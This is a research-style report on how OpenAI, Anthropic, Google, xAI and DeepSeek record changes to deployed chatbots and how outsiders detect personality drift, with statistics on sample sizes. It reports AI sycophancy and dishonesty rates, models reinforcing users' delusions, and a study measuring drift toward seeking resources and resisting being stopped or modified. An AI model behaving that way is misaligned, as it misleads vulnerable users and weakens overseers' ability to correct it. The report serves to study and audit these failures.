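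The October 2026 card has the largest change in answer length. 华尔街见闻's *GPT-6今起免费用，拒答变少，话变多了* (2026), on a Chinese financial news site, cited the figures from the clinicians' test, where Luna's average answer grew from 2,920 characters to 5,289 and Sol's from 2,894 to 4,360. It also reported that Luna's score on a test of emotional reliance among users under 18 fell from 0.927 to 0.734. This means the share of replies that broke OpenAI's rules for teenagers rose from about 7% to about 27% on those deliberately hard cases. OpenAI published that result the day it announced GPT-6 for ordinary chats, but in a 24-page safety document, not the release note.

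## How did Anthropic, Google, xAI and DeepSeek record changes to models already in use?

These four developers have also changed chat models without renaming them, and each kept a different kind of record. Anthropic publishes Claude's system prompts, Google revises its model cards, and DeepSeek lists the models it has offered under the same name. xAI has published both prompts and model cards, but people used Grok 4.1 for two weeks before the company announced it. None of these records would let a user identify everything that changed a chatbot's personality.

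### Published prompts

In August 2024, Anthropic's Alex Albert announced on X that the company would "log changes we make" to Claude's default system prompts, according to Tech.co's *Secrets of Claude AI to Be Revealed With System Prompt Release Notes*. The log covered the web and phone apps, with separate prompts for the Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models.

A log like this gives the exact wording of each change, so outsiders can compare versions. *What we can learn from Anthropic's System prompt updates* (2025), by PromptLayer, a company that sells tools for managing prompts, reviews more than 15 versions. One added line instructed Claude 3 Opus to briefly remind users who asked for very obscure information that it might hallucinate. A user who noticed this small change of manner could have traced it to that line. ChatGPT's users had no such log in April 2025 and had to rely on someone who was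 good at extracting prompts.

But a prompt records what a company asked the model to do, which may differ from what the model did. A new line against flattery could mean that the model will flatter less, or that it has been flattering too much and the line will hardly help. A dated log entry can announce an update, but it can't end the documentation lag because it doesn't describe how the model behaves.

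The log is also incomplete. In March 2026 Anthropic wrote that its apps used "a system prompt", which a reader could reasonably have taken to mean that the log covered everything. By November Anthropic had disclosed that it leaves some versions out. Chats with web search use an unpublished version, so someone whose Claude changed in one of those chats can't use the log to rule out the prompt as the cause.

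Anthropic also gave Claude instructions partway through conversations. In 2025 its software began attaching reminders to users' messages in long chats. Users who got Claude to repeat the reminders found instructions to avoid praise and emoji and to watch for signs of mania or psychosis. Many complained that Claude had turned cold or suspicious in the middle of a friendly conversation. Anthropic had reason to add the reminders, because a model can drift into endorsing a user's delusions over a long chat. Anthropic later mentioned in its published prompt that such reminders might appear, but didn't give their wording. Even a complete log of opening prompts would have omitted the reminders, because they were added after a conversation had begun and could change Claude's manner partway through it.

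xAI started publishing prompts after a scandal. On 14 May 2025, Grok's account on X began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. The next day xAI blamed an unauthorised change to the prompt, which it said had directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a site for sharing code, so that the public could review every change.

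In July, xAI added an instruction to Grok's published prompt not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. When Grok began posting antisemitic messages on 8 July, outsiders could find the instruction there, and they could also see xAI remove it. On 12 July, however, xAI blamed other instructions, which had reached Grok through a change to the software around the model and had been active for about 16 hours. The GitHub log had therefore led outsiders to a real change that, by xAI's account, was not the main cause.

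Outsiders cannot check that a published prompt is the one a chatbot is using, so Abraham and Bucknall left the content of prompts out of their scoring.

### New models behind old names

A prompt log doesn't record retraining. On 22 October 2024, Anthropic replaced Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a retrained model of the same name. It announced the change that day and published an addendum to the model card with the new version's test results. Developers could tell the two apart by the dates in their API names, but app users had no new version number. Many of them began calling the model Claude 3.6, which seems to be why Anthropic named the next one Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

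Anthropic's handling compares well with OpenAI's 73-day delay in publishing scores for the warmer GPT-5. But Anthropic's addendum mainly covered abilities and safety, so it was of limited use to readers who wanted to know whether Claude had become more talkative or more willing to disagree.

Anthropic has since made it easier to match a system card to a model. According to Abraham and Bucknall, Anthropic's API names for models from Claude 4.6 onwards have no dates, but each refers to a fixed snapshot, and the Claude Opus 4.7 system card states that Anthropic ran its evaluations on the final released snapshot. For some dangerous capabilities, though, Anthropic reported the highest result from several internal versions. It also offers convenience aliases that "update over time".

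DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, relied on an alias for much longer. Its customers could call deepseek-chat from May 2024 and never change their code, while the company replaced the model behind the name again and again. DeepSeek's *Change Log* records ten releases in nineteen months:

| Date | Model behind deepseek-chat | What the entry said about manner |
|---|---|---|
| 17 May 2024 | V2-0517 | Nothing, though it follows instructions better |
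| 28 June 2024 | V2-0628 | Better at playing characters |
| 5 September 2024 | V2.5 | "Better aligns with human preferences"; improved writing |
| 10 December 2024 | V2.5-1210 | Improved writing |
| 26 December 2024 | V3 | Nothing |
| 24 March 2025 | V3-0324 | Chinese writing closer to the style of R1, its reasoning model |
| 21 August 2025 | V3.1 | Nothing |
| 22 September 2025 | V3.1-Terminus | Less mixing of Chinese and English; fewer odd characters |
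| 29 September 2025 | V3.2-Exp | Nothing |
| 1 December 2025 | V3.2 | Nothing |

DeepSeek's record of which model answered on which day is better than anything OpenAI published for chatgpt-4o-latest. A developer who saved a conversation from November 2024 can look up that it came from V2.5. DeepSeek also released the weights of most of these models, so researchers can still run them to investigate questions nobody thought of at the time.

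The entries contain far less about how the models talked. The largest change may have been the move to V3 in December 2024, when DeepSeek put a new generation of model under the same name and told customers only that "The API remains unchanged". Some entries link to longer announcements, but none of the ten itself contains anything about warmth, flattery or candour. Abraham and Bucknall also found no quantitative safety results from DeepSeek, so there was no card to make up for the short entries.

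DeepSeek's log is careful, but it contains a small error. In the entry for 20 January 2025, DeepSeek introduces deepseek-reasoner as the new R1 model, then tells developers they can use that name to call V3.

DeepSeek emailed developers about V3.1 within about a day of the release. DeepSeek's *Important Update* (2025) promised better performance on agent tasks and more efficient reasoning, and warned that "Legacy models will be retired". A customer who liked the March model's manner would have had to run it themselves or find another host.

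In April 2026 DeepSeek pointed deepseek-chat at an eleventh model, V4-Flash, and announced that it would discontinue the name on 24 July. It continued the practice with deepseek-flash, a name it introduced in September for its latest Flash model, and put a new version behind that name on 17 October. In its entry for that day, DeepSeek said that the app and website had changed too, and that the new model's output was shorter. Chat users might notice shorter output, but DeepSeek presented it as a way to lower the cost of tasks.

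### The Gemini name with a date in it

On 6 May 2025, Google released a newer version of gemini-2.5-pro-preview-03-25, called 05-06, and redirected the old name to it, so software requesting the March model got the May one. This was more surprising than a change to an alias, because the old name looked like a fixed snapshot.

Google announced the redirect the same day in *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview* (Kilpatrick, 2025), but the announcement was mostly about coding. It explained only near the end that the old name already led to the new model, so customers didn't need to change anything. Willison (2025) rushed out an unnecessary software update to support the new name before reaching that sentence. Google also recorded the redirect in its API changelog.

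Some customers missed both notices. In a forum thread, *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 03-25 discontinue plan* (2025), a developer who had received an email about the retirement of 05-06 asked what would happen to 03-25, adding, "We're using it." Another user replied that 03-25 had been removed weeks earlier, except perhaps on Vertex, Google's service for businesses. The developer had been using a different model without knowing it, because requests to the old name were redirected and still returned plausible answers. If the name had been shut off instead, those requests would have produced errors.

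The March model also had two names, one for the free experimental version and one for the paid preview. In *What is the status of Gemini Pro 03-25 (free) -> 05-06 remapping?* (2025), a developer tried to work out which model was answering on the day after the announcement. The API's replies still gave the model name as gemini-2.5-pro-exp-03-25, the free experimental version. Another user explained that Google had redirected only the paid preview. Google's changelog names the paid version, but Kilpatrick's announcement refers only to "03-25".

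Google could fairly say that it had labelled the model a preview, but its own figures make it doubtful that the replacement was better. It updated the model card on 9 May and printed both versions' scores side by side. Of the eleven benchmarks that allow a comparison, the May version did better on two, both for coding, and worse on nine. Most of the drops were about a point or two, although its score on a mathematics competition fell from 86.7% to 83.0%. Google described performance as similar overall, with a significant improvement in code. Customers who used Gemini for coding probably gained from the redirect, but others had reason to want the old model back.

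Google repeated the procedure in June. It released another version, 06-05, and on 17 June made it the stable Gemini 2.5 Pro, which it said had "no changes from the 06-05 preview" (Basu Mallick and Kilpatrick, 2025, *Gemini 2.5*). On 26 June it redirected both older preview names to the stable model. The name ending in 03-25 had now pointed to three different models in less than three months.

In *Has version 05-06 of 2.5pro been deprecated?*, a paying customer complained that the "style, level of detail, and correctness" had all become worse under the 05-06 name, and that the output now resembled the stable model's. A forum reply confirmed the redirect, as the customer had guessed, and pointed to the changelog. Google had announced the redirect in advance, but this customer had missed the announcement. Others had objected before the change. In *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview 05-06 deprecation notice*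 (2025), one developer reported that the June model hallucinated in security work, and another had an agent that worked well with 05-06 but was too slow with its replacement.

The practice continued into 2026. On 26 February Google announced that it would shut down gemini-3-pro-preview, and on 9 March it redirected that name to Gemini 3.1 Pro. Customers had eleven days' notice, but a developer who read "shut down" might have expected calls to the old name to fail.

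### What Google wrote about Gemini's manner

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on 25 March 2025 and published its first model card, the *Gemini 2.5 Pro Preview Model Card* (2025), 22 days later, on 16 April. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that the model still had no card, which critics considered a breach of the company's public commitments. Bankston, an AI governance expert quoted by Fortune, thought the delay and the missing safety results suggested that Google had not finished its testing, or possibly that it had a new policy of holding results back until a model was available to all of its users.

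The May revision was much quicker. Kilpatrick said on 6 May that Google had already updated the card, and the surviving revision is dated three days later. That revision lists the exact API versions Google used for the benchmarks, which few cards do. Google had added a sentence saying that cards might be updated "as the model is improved or revised", and Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* (2025) keeps it.

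Google's card includes a score for tone, but only for the tone of refusals. The March version scored 5.7% better than Gemini 1.5 Pro, and the May version scored 7.9% better. In unusually plain language for a model card, Google admitted that refusals could still seem "preachy".

But the May model still drew complaints about its style despite its better tone score, presumably because most replies aren't refusals. When Google released the June version, it said it had "addressed feedback from our previous 2.5 Pro release" by improving the model's style and structure. Neither the May announcement nor the revised card had discussed style in ordinary conversation.

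The Gemini app has its own release notes. In April 2025 Google gave Gemini 2.0 Flash, the stable model available to all users, a "more natural, collaborative, and adaptive conversational style" without changing its name. Li (2025), in *Gemini app rolls out ‘more natural’ 2.0 Flash conversational style*, reported that the entry was dated 19 April but Google had added it the following week. Anyone reading the notes today would think Google announced the change on time. Li also noted that Google had quietly updated its stable model before.

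The entry suggested ways to "feel the difference", such as chatting about one's interests or asking for a creative perspective, but didn't explain what difference to expect. The update was also announced late.

Google did better on 25 September 2025, when it wrote in its *Release Notes* that an updated Gemini 2.5 Flash now used headers, lists and tables to make complicated answers clearer, a change users can quickly check. On 18 November it said that Gemini 3 Pro's answers were better formatted and more concise. After that, Google mostly stopped describing manner when it changed models. Its entries for Gemini 3 Flash, 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash, from December 2025 to July 2026, cover speed, reasoning and the tasks people might try. The omission matters most for Gemini 3 Flash, because it became the app's default.

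By 2026 Google was publishing its model cards on time. Google DeepMind's *Model cards* index lists the date each card was last updated, and the dates for Gemini 3.1 Pro, 3.5 Flash and 3.6 Flash match the days those models reached the Gemini app. Google had therefore published all three cards by launch day and had not revised them since. The index can't show whether the models in the app had also stayed the same.

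### Grok 4.1 before its announcement

xAI announced Grok 4.1 on 17 November 2025. In xAI's *Grok 4.1* (2025), the company disclosed that it had already run a "silent rollout" from 1 to 14 November, sending a growing share of traffic on Grok's website, its apps and X to preliminary versions. In blind comparisons during the trial, people preferred the new model's replies to the old one's 64.78% of the time.

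Personality was a main aim of the update. xAI had used reinforcement learning, with other AI models judging the replies, to improve the model's style and personality, and wanted Grok to be more perceptive and more "coherent in personality". People who thought Grok had become more emotional in early November may have been right, but they waited up to 16 days for a notice that could confirm it.

xAI could have announced that a trial was under way without revealing who was in it. That would have kept the trial blind, which matters because people who know they have the new model may judge it differently. Two weeks is also long for an undisclosed trial of how a chatbot responds to people's emotions. xAI did not say what share of traffic the preliminary versions eventually received. Because there were several of them, the later test results may not describe what those users had.

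When xAI did announce the model, it showed the change in manner more clearly than most release notes do, by printing old and new replies to the same prompts. One prompt came from someone who missed their cat. The previous Grok offered brief sympathy and asked for a favourite memory, while Grok 4.1 called the ache "brutal", imagined the quiet places where the cat used to sleep, and ended with a heart. When asked what to see in San Francisco, the new model dropped the old one's repeated headings for why to visit and what to do. xAI chose the examples, so they may make the new version look better, but readers can see what sort of difference to expect.

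The less flattering evidence was in a separate document. xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025), published the same day, compares the new model with Grok 4:

| Test | Grok 4 | Grok 4.1, reasoning first | Grok 4.1, answering directly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sycophancy rate | 0.07 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| Dishonesty rate | 0.43 | 0.49 | 0.46 |

In the sycophancy test, a user asks a factual question and suggests a wrong answer, such as nitrogen for the missing element in sodium bicarbonate. The version that reasons first was nearly three times as likely as Grok 4 to go along with the user. The dishonesty test gives a model a reason to lie, then compares its answer with what it says it believes when asked separately. Dishonesty rose less than sycophancy did.

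xAI's commentary doesn't mention either increase. It says that training the model to be honest reduced how often it lied, and that similar training reduced its sycophancy. Both statements may be true if xAI was comparing Grok 4.1 with a version that had not received this training, but the card has no figures for such a version. A reader who skipped the table would have come away with the wrong impression of how the new model compared with the old one. The announcement itself links to the card but gives neither figure.

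xAI's card doesn't establish that the work on personality increased sycophancy, because it covers only one kind of sycophancy and xAI changed many things at once. The two may be related, since OpenAI's sycophantic April 2025 update had also pleased users in trials. Either way, the 65% preference rate didn't show that the model was candid, and xAI had the evidence to say so.

Gizmodo noticed the figures and tested Grok 4.1 with a fictional parent who wanted to stop an adult child from transitioning. It found the model eager to please, whereas ChatGPT 5.1 had "pushed back hard". Gizmodo asked xAI for comment and received an automatic reply. The same week, users shared dozens of examples of Grok ranking Elon Musk above elite athletes and Albert Einstein, according to VentureBeat (2025). The card's sycophancy rate would not have predicted this, because excessive praise for the company's owner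 is a different fault from giving in to the user.

While testing Grok 4.1, xAI discovered that the refusal results in its previous model cards came only from English prompts, although the test was meant to cover several languages. To its credit, xAI reported the error in the Grok 4.1 card and warned readers not to compare the old and new results.

### Which changes each record catches

The table compares the main cases using the same questions. "None identified" means that no public document with test results for that change has been found.

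| Change | First public notice | First test results | Main omission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet retrained, 22 October 2024 | Same day | Same day | A new version number |
| deepseek-chat moved to V3, 26 December 2024 | Same day | None for safety or manner identified | Any description of manner in the log |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash's style, April 2025 | The following week | None identified | What would sound different |
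| Gemini 2.5 Pro name redirected, 6 May 2025 | Same day | By 9 May | Style outside refusals |
| Grok's prompt on X, 14 May 2025 | Next day, after complaints | None identified | The wording that caused the replies |
| Claude's long-chat reminders, 2025 | No dated notice identified | None identified | The reminders' wording |
| Grok 4.1 trial, from 1 November 2025 | 17 November | 17 November | Which version each user had |

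A prompt log would not have helped with most of these changes, because the developer had replaced or retrained the model. A model card, by contrast, can miss later changes to the prompt. xAI tested Grok 4.1 for sycophancy with its production system prompt, which is sensible because users get the model and the prompt together. But the results apply only to that combination, and in July, instructions in use for less than a day had transformed how Grok talked. xAI ran its emotional intelligence test with no system prompt, as that benchmark requires, so those scores describe a configuration the public never used.

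Even if a company publishes both records, they leave out anything it adds between the prompt and the reply, such as Claude's reminders and the July instructions to Grok. They also leave out the technical faults that made some of Claude's answers worse in August and September 2025.

An alias log like DeepSeek's has a narrower purpose, but users can still learn from it where a change occurred. On 31 July 2026 DeepSeek updated the model behind deepseek-v4-flash, saying that the new version had the same architecture and size and "was only re-post-trained", and that the models in its app and on its website had not changed. Customers therefore knew what had changed and who was affected, but DeepSeek did not describe how the retrained model's replies would read.

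## Can outsiders tell when a model's personality has changed?

Outsiders can detect large personality changes, sometimes before the developer explains them. They are much worse at dating a change, finding its cause or detecting a small one. Careful measurement can help detect small changes, but researchers have so far tried the best method only on models they altered themselves.

### When users complain

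Users who complained about ChatGPT's flattery in April 2025 were right, as OpenAI confirmed within days. Other waves of complaints are harder to judge. In late 2023, people said that GPT-4 had grown lazy, simplifying its answers, leaving users to do the work themselves and refusing some tasks. Mollick tested it informally and thought they might be right, according to CIO Dive. On 8 December OpenAI (2023) replied on X: "we haven't updated the model since Nov 11th, and this certainly isn't intentional".

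When one user asked how a model could behave differently if nobody had changed it, OpenAI replied that it didn't think the model had "somehow changed itself", Search Engine Roundtable reported. OpenAI said perhaps only some prompts were affected, so customers and employees could take a long time to notice a problem.

The complaints are compatible with OpenAI's statement that it had not updated the model since 11 November, because the model people were using, GPT-4 Turbo, was new. OpenAI added that two training runs on the same data can produce models with noticeably different personalities, writing styles and refusal habits. Users may have needed several weeks to come across the tasks that the new model tended to leave unfinished.

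OpenAI's next steps suggest that the laziness was real. On 25 January 2024, OpenAI's *New embedding models and API updates* (2024) announced a version "intended to reduce cases of 'laziness'". In February, Altman said that ChatGPT "should now be much less lazy" (quoted in Nagpaul, 2024, *Sam Altman says ChatGPT ‘should now be much less lazy!’*). But the complaints were a poor guide to when the problem began because, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI looks into complaints about "lazy" ChatGPT with GPT-4*, people had been saying for months that GPT-4 was getting worse, and the model had changed at least once in that time.

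Users' impressions were also a poor guide to the cause. One popular theory about why GPT-4 seemed to be doing less work was that it had learned from its training text that people do less in December. Rob Lynch, who worked for a legal data company, gave GPT-4 Turbo the same coding task 477 times with a May date in the system prompt and 477 times with a December date. The answers averaged 4,298 characters for May and 4,086 for December, according to figures Willison quoted. Chance alone would produce a gap that large less than once in four million tries. But Lynch used only one task, so the result is weak evidence about any other. Some people could not reproduce it, and the computer scientist Matei Zaharia thought such a small effect might be due to chance.

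In August and September 2025, Claude's users complained of worse and inconsistent answers. Anthropic said the cause was "infrastructure bugs alone". InfoQ's *Anthropic Reveals Three Infrastructure Bugs behind Claude Performance Issues* (2025) lists the three faults:

- A routing error affected some requests to Claude Sonnet 4. In the worst hour, on 31 August, it affected 16% of them.
- Wrongly configured servers corrupted some output from Opus 4.1, Opus 4 and Sonnet 4 in late August and early September.
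- A fault in a compiler, the software that prepares a model's calculations for a particular chip, affected Haiku 3.5 for almost two weeks.

Even in that worst hour, the routing error affected only 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. One user could have found Claude hopeless while another, asking the same model much the same question, saw nothing wrong. Anthropic said this mixture of symptoms had made the reports confusing. The error began on 5 August, but Anthropic's incident log, *Model output quality* (2025), did not explain it until 9 September, 35 days later. In that entry, Anthropic thanked users for detailed reports that had helped it isolate the faults, and denied ever intentionally lowering quality to cope with demand.

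Something similar happened in spring 2026 with Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, although this time the company had changed the product on purpose. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces a month of complaints to three changes. On 4 March the company reduced the default amount of reasoning. On 26 March it introduced a bug that repeatedly deleted Claude's earlier reasoning, which made it seem forgetful. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited most final replies to 100 words.

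Anthropic had tested the new line for several weeks and found no harm. After the complaints, it ran a broader set of tests, and one showed a 3% drop. It removed the line on 20 April and said that users' reports, especially specific examples its engineers could reproduce, had led it to the faults. It also admitted that in early March it had struggled to distinguish the complaints from "normal variation in user feedback".

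That admission points to the main weakness of complaints as evidence. People always complain about chatbots, so a developer has to decide whether this week's complaints mean more than last week's. In *Study claims ChatGPT is losing capability, but some experts aren’t convinced* (2023), Willison suspected that users were noticing more of GPT-4's flaws as the novelty wore off. None of the episodes above was clearly a false alarm, but that may be because people remember the complaints that a company eventually confirmed, and nobody seems to have counted the others.

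User complaints are most useful for detecting changes that are sudden, obvious and unwelcome, or that appear only in unusual conditions the developer didn't test. They are little help in estimating how often the new behaviour occurs. Outsiders also can't tell from complaints whether the cause is new weights, a new system prompt or a faulty server, because all three look the same to users. Complaints are least useful for detecting changes that people enjoy, such as slightly more flattery.

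### GPT-4 between March and June 2023

Researchers can avoid some of these problems by asking two versions the same questions. In *How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?*, Chen, Zaharia and Zou (2023) did this through the API with the March and June 2023 snapshots of both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5.

Some of the clearest results in "How Is ChatGPT's Behavior Changing over Time?" concern GPT-4's manner. On 1,506 questions from opinion polls, the March 2023 version chose an answer 97.6% of the time and the June 2023 version 22.1%. Asked whether the United States would become less important in the world, the June version replied that as an AI it had no personal opinions. It also gave less explanation when it refused a request, and the average reply to a set of sensitive questions shrank from more than 600 characters to about 140. When the researchers told GPT-4 not to say "sorry" or "as an AI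 model", the March version followed the instruction on 74% of the sensitive questions and the June version on 19%.

GPT-3.5 answered nearly all the poll questions in both March and June, but its answers changed on 27% of them. Language models' answers vary from one attempt to the next, so Chen and colleagues also ran each version twice. Between the two runs, the March version's answers differed on 2.8% of the questions and the June version's on 7.0%. Most of the 27% therefore came from differences between the versions.

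The public paid more attention to the test on prime numbers. In the first version of the study, GPT-4 recognised 97.6% of 500 primes in March and 2.4% in June, which Scientific American's *Yes, AI Models Can Get Worse over Time* called "a complete reversal in apparent accuracy". Many readers concluded that GPT-4 had become less intelligent.

Narayanan and Kapoor, in *Is GPT-4 getting worse over time?*, objected that the study had confused behaviour with capability. Every number in the test was prime, so a model that always answered "yes" would get full marks. They tried 500 composite numbers and found that the March version nearly always guessed "prime" and the June version "composite", so neither was really checking. The study had also marked down GPT-4's computer code because the June version put formatting marks around it, which stopped it running as submitted.

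The revised paper largely supports them. With the formatting marks removed, the share of programs that worked rose from 52% in March to 70% in June. With 500 composite numbers added to the primes, accuracy fell from 84.0% in March to 51.1% in June, and the June version called nearly 99% of all the numbers composite.

The March score of 84% looks inconsistent with Narayanan and Kapoor's finding that this version, too, was guessing. The difference is probably due to the numbers tested. Chen and colleagues drew theirs from all composites between 1,000 and 20,000, more than half of which are even and therefore easy. Narayanan and Kapoor excluded any number with a factor below 30.

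Narayanan and Kapoor's objection matters less for personality, because personality is a kind of behaviour. A model that stops giving opinions has changed its personality even if it could still give them. They themselves pointed out that a change in behaviour can disrupt someone's work as much as a loss of ability.

How much change a study finds in a model's behaviour also depends on what it measures. Chen and colleagues mention ChatLog, an earlier project that recorded ChatGPT's answers over time and found that scores on common benchmarks mostly shifted by less than 5%. Those benchmarks would not have shown that GPT-4 had stopped answering opinion polls.

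### Changes between generations

Later audits have compared successive generations of models. In *The Moving Target*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) tested three generations each of four open model lines, Yi, Qwen, Mistral and Gemma. They objected to quoting one trust score for a whole line without saying when it was measured. They used five benchmarks related to trust and worded the instructions for each in three ways, producing 180 evaluations and 36,000 answers, according to the paper's conference abstract. Scores changed between neighbouring generations by much more than the researchers would have expected from chance.

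In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, Kaplan (2026) reports that M. Z. Naser (2026) traced changes in moral values across released editions of 14 models. Both studies give good reason not to apply an old model's score to a new one. But in both, users could see from the name that the model was new. A change is harder to study when the name stays the same, because testers may not know there are two versions to compare.

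### Testing ChatGPT in the app and through the API

In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) came across a personality change while studying how ChatGPT treats someone drifting into delusion. They also wanted to know whether the API, which most researchers use, gives the same results as the app.

The researchers started with 14 opening messages from SpiralBench, an existing test. Five suggested mania or psychosis, five were about conspiracies, and four were more open-ended. In one, the user has slept for two hours, believes that lifts are stopping at whichever floor they think of, and wants a work plan to suit this state. An open model called Kimi K2 then played the user. It was instructed to be trusting and willing to follow ChatGPT into delusional thinking, but not to lead it there.

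Each conversation lasted 20 turns. The researchers ran all 14 with GPT-4o and with GPT-5 Instant, once in the app and once through the API aliases that OpenAI said matched the app. That made 56 conversations and 1,120 replies. Research assistants copied every app message by hand, using new paid accounts and temporary chats so that one conversation couldn't influence the next.

Two assistants graded each reply for four harmful behaviours and four helpful ones, rating every instance from 1 (mild) to 3 (strong). The table gives the average total per reply. A reply with several instances can score well above 3.

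| Behaviour | GPT-4o, API | GPT-4o, app | GPT-5, API | GPT-5, app |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All harmful behaviours | 12.70 | 7.40 | 1.95 | 2.26 |
| Reinforcing delusions | 6.59 | 3.57 | 1.02 | 1.06 |
| Sycophancy | 1.98 | 1.66 | 0.77 | 0.78 |
| All helpful behaviours | 0.29 | 2.39 | 5.05 | 3.22 |
| Pushing back | 0.06 | 0.31 | 0.63 | 0.44 |
| Suggesting outside help | 0.02 | 0.81 | 1.50 | 0.85 |

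GPT-4o behaved very differently in the app and through the API. A researcher who used only the API would have concluded that it almost never told a troubled user to seek help, although in the app it did so fairly often. GPT-5 differed less, and its API version behaved somewhat better than the app version. So no simple correction would turn an API result into an app result.

The app may have had a different system prompt or extra filters. It may also have routed some conversations to other models, as OpenAI was already doing with some sensitive ChatGPT conversations by early October 2025, when the researchers ran their API tests. If the app tests took place at about the same time, GPT-5 may have written some of the replies attributed to GPT-4o. The results fit this explanation. In the app, GPT-4o's helpful behaviour outweighed the harmful in three of the five conversations about mania or psychosis,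 but in none of the five about conspiracies. However, the study doesn't report which model wrote each reply.

The comparison between models in the app is more straightforward. GPT-5 scored less than a third as high as GPT-4o for harmful behaviour and about half as high for sycophancy, but it hardly pushed back more. Kirgis and colleagues describe GPT-5's sycophancy score of 0.78 as nearly one instance per turn. The true rate must be somewhat lower, because a strong instance adds 2 or 3 to the score.

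In long conversations in the app, GPT-4o and GPT-5 suggested outside help about equally often overall, but at different points. GPT-4o did so most at around the fourth turn and then less and less, whereas GPT-5 did so more often as the user got worse. Single questions would have missed this difference, and a test that stopped after a few turns would have favoured GPT-4o.

The researchers then compared their October API results with SpiralBench's mid-August results for the same 14 messages. In August, the model behind gpt-5-chat-latest scored roughly ten times higher for harmful behaviour than for helpful behaviour. By early October, the model behind the same name scored higher for helpful behaviour than for harmful. A fixed August snapshot of GPT-5 graded this comparison.

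The evidence for this reversal is fairly strong, even though it comes from one set of 14 conversations on each date. GPT-4o's scores stayed about level over the same period, so a change in the test or the grading probably doesn't explain it. The exact scores are less certain, because Kimi K2 played the user in place of a real person and the two human graders agreed only moderately, with a correlation of 0.41 across all behaviours and 0.21 for sycophancy. Each agreed more closely with the GPT-5 grader than with the other human.

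The reversal doesn't show that OpenAI had updated the model silently. If the researchers tested after the distress update of 3 October, they probably measured a change that OpenAI had announced.

The August result remained an accurate record of the August model, and without it nobody outside OpenAI could have detected the reversal. Kirgis and colleagues therefore overstated the problem when they concluded that testing is "practically for naught" if a company can replace a model the next day. But the record existed only because SpiralBench's developer happened to run the test in time.

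### How many replies does a comparison need?

The reversal was large enough to show up in 14 conversations. For a smaller change, outsiders need many more replies. Suppose that 10% of the old version's replies are sycophantic and 15% of the new version's are. Researchers conventionally want a test that gives a false alarm only 5% of the time when nothing has changed, and that detects a real change of the expected size 80% of the time. These two requirements supply the numbers 1.96 and 0.84 in the usual formula for the replies needed from each version:

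n ≈ (1.96 + 0.84)² × (0.10 × 0.90 + 0.15 × 0.85) ÷ (0.15 − 0.10)² ≈ 682

A slightly more exact formula gives 686, so a tester should plan for about 690 independent replies per version, or 1,380 in all. The number depends heavily on the size of the change:

| Sycophantic replies, old version | New version | Replies needed from each |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 11% | About 15,000 |
| 10% | 15% | About 690 |
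| 10% | 20% | About 200 |
| 10% | 40% | About 32 |

Someone who asks ChatGPT ten questions a day would need 69 days to collect 690 replies from one version, but the warmer GPT-5 of August 2025 was the default for only 49 days. The user would also have to judge every reply correctly, and flattery about oneself is hard to recognise. A version that is sycophantic in 10% of its replies will quite often produce as few as 6 or as many as 14 sycophantic replies in 100, so one person's impression that ChatGPT has become a bit more flattering is weak evidence of a change.

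Some real changes would be easier to detect. Sycophancy rose from 7% in Grok 4 to 19% in the reasoning version of Grok 4.1. If outsiders had known to test Grok during the unannounced trial, about 120 replies from each model would have given them an 80% chance of detecting the increase.

The replies also have to be independent. Asking one question 690 times measures only the model's behaviour on that question, which was the problem with Lynch's test of the December theory. Rewording the question helps only partly. Kaplan found that the similarity between answers to reworded questions could triple the variance of a comparison, so in the worst case a tester would need about 2,070 replies instead of 690.

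Changes in rare behaviour take even more effort to detect. Kaplan calculates that distinguishing a rate of 0.4% from one of 0.9% requires about 4,000 independent replies from each version. This makes it very hard to test for the worst failures, such as encouraging a delusion, which may be rare in ordinary use.

### What a finding of "no change" can mean

Kaplan, who teaches at Stanford, proposed in October 2026 to test for drift the way a laboratory checks a scale. The scale should give the same reading twice for the same object, read known weights correctly, and come with a statement of the smallest difference it can detect. According to Kaplan, earlier studies of deployed models, including those of Chen and Kirgis and their colleagues, did not state the smallest difference they could detect.

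The main experiments tested whether a model seeks more resources or influence than its task needs, accepts being stopped or modified, and refuses harmful requests. For each of the first two tendencies, Kaplan wrote 30 questions and had another model reword each in six ways. A separate language model then sorted the replies into categories.

The first check was to sample an unchanged model twice. Kaplan did this with 40 models and settings on the questions about self-interest. The two samples typically differed by about 3 percentage points. In 2 of the 40 cases the difference looked statistically significant, about as many as we would expect by chance.

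Next, Kaplan created drift of known strength by training models on 6,000 medical questions and varying the share of answers that were subtly harmful. As that share rose, one model, with its step-by-step reasoning switched off, gave fewer acceptable answers about self-interest. Compared with the same model trained only on correct advice, the drop was 5 points when a quarter of the advice was harmful, 15 at half, 30 at three-quarters and 43 when all of it was.

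With reasoning on, the same altered models showed no detectable drift until 90% of the advice was harmful. Even 256 tokens of reasoning hid most of the change when three-quarters of the advice was harmful. A tester who uses only a chatbot's default setting could therefore miss a change that appears when a user or the developer turns reasoning off. The result is less worrying for modest cuts in thinking time, like those OpenAI made in early 2026, because a little reasoning was enough to hide most of the change.

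Kaplan's last requirement is that testers who find no change report how large a change they could have missed. For the model trained on data that was three-quarters harmful advice, with reasoning on, the test could have missed a change of about 3 points in either direction. In some other comparisons the replies varied more, and 30 questions could not rule out a change of 5 points.

Developers rarely report the smallest change their tests could have detected. In its release note on the warmer GPT-5, for example, OpenAI said that sycophancy hadn't increased but left this figure out. If its tests could have missed a rise from 10% to 15%, they were much weaker evidence of no increase than the note implied.

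Kaplan also found that an unmodified model's score varied by up to about 3 points between servers, so a small shift that an outsider measures may come from the equipment. In a preliminary run, Kaplan's average across seven tendencies showed no clear change even though the self-interest score had fallen by about 18 points. A single score for "personality" could likewise hide a large change in flattery.

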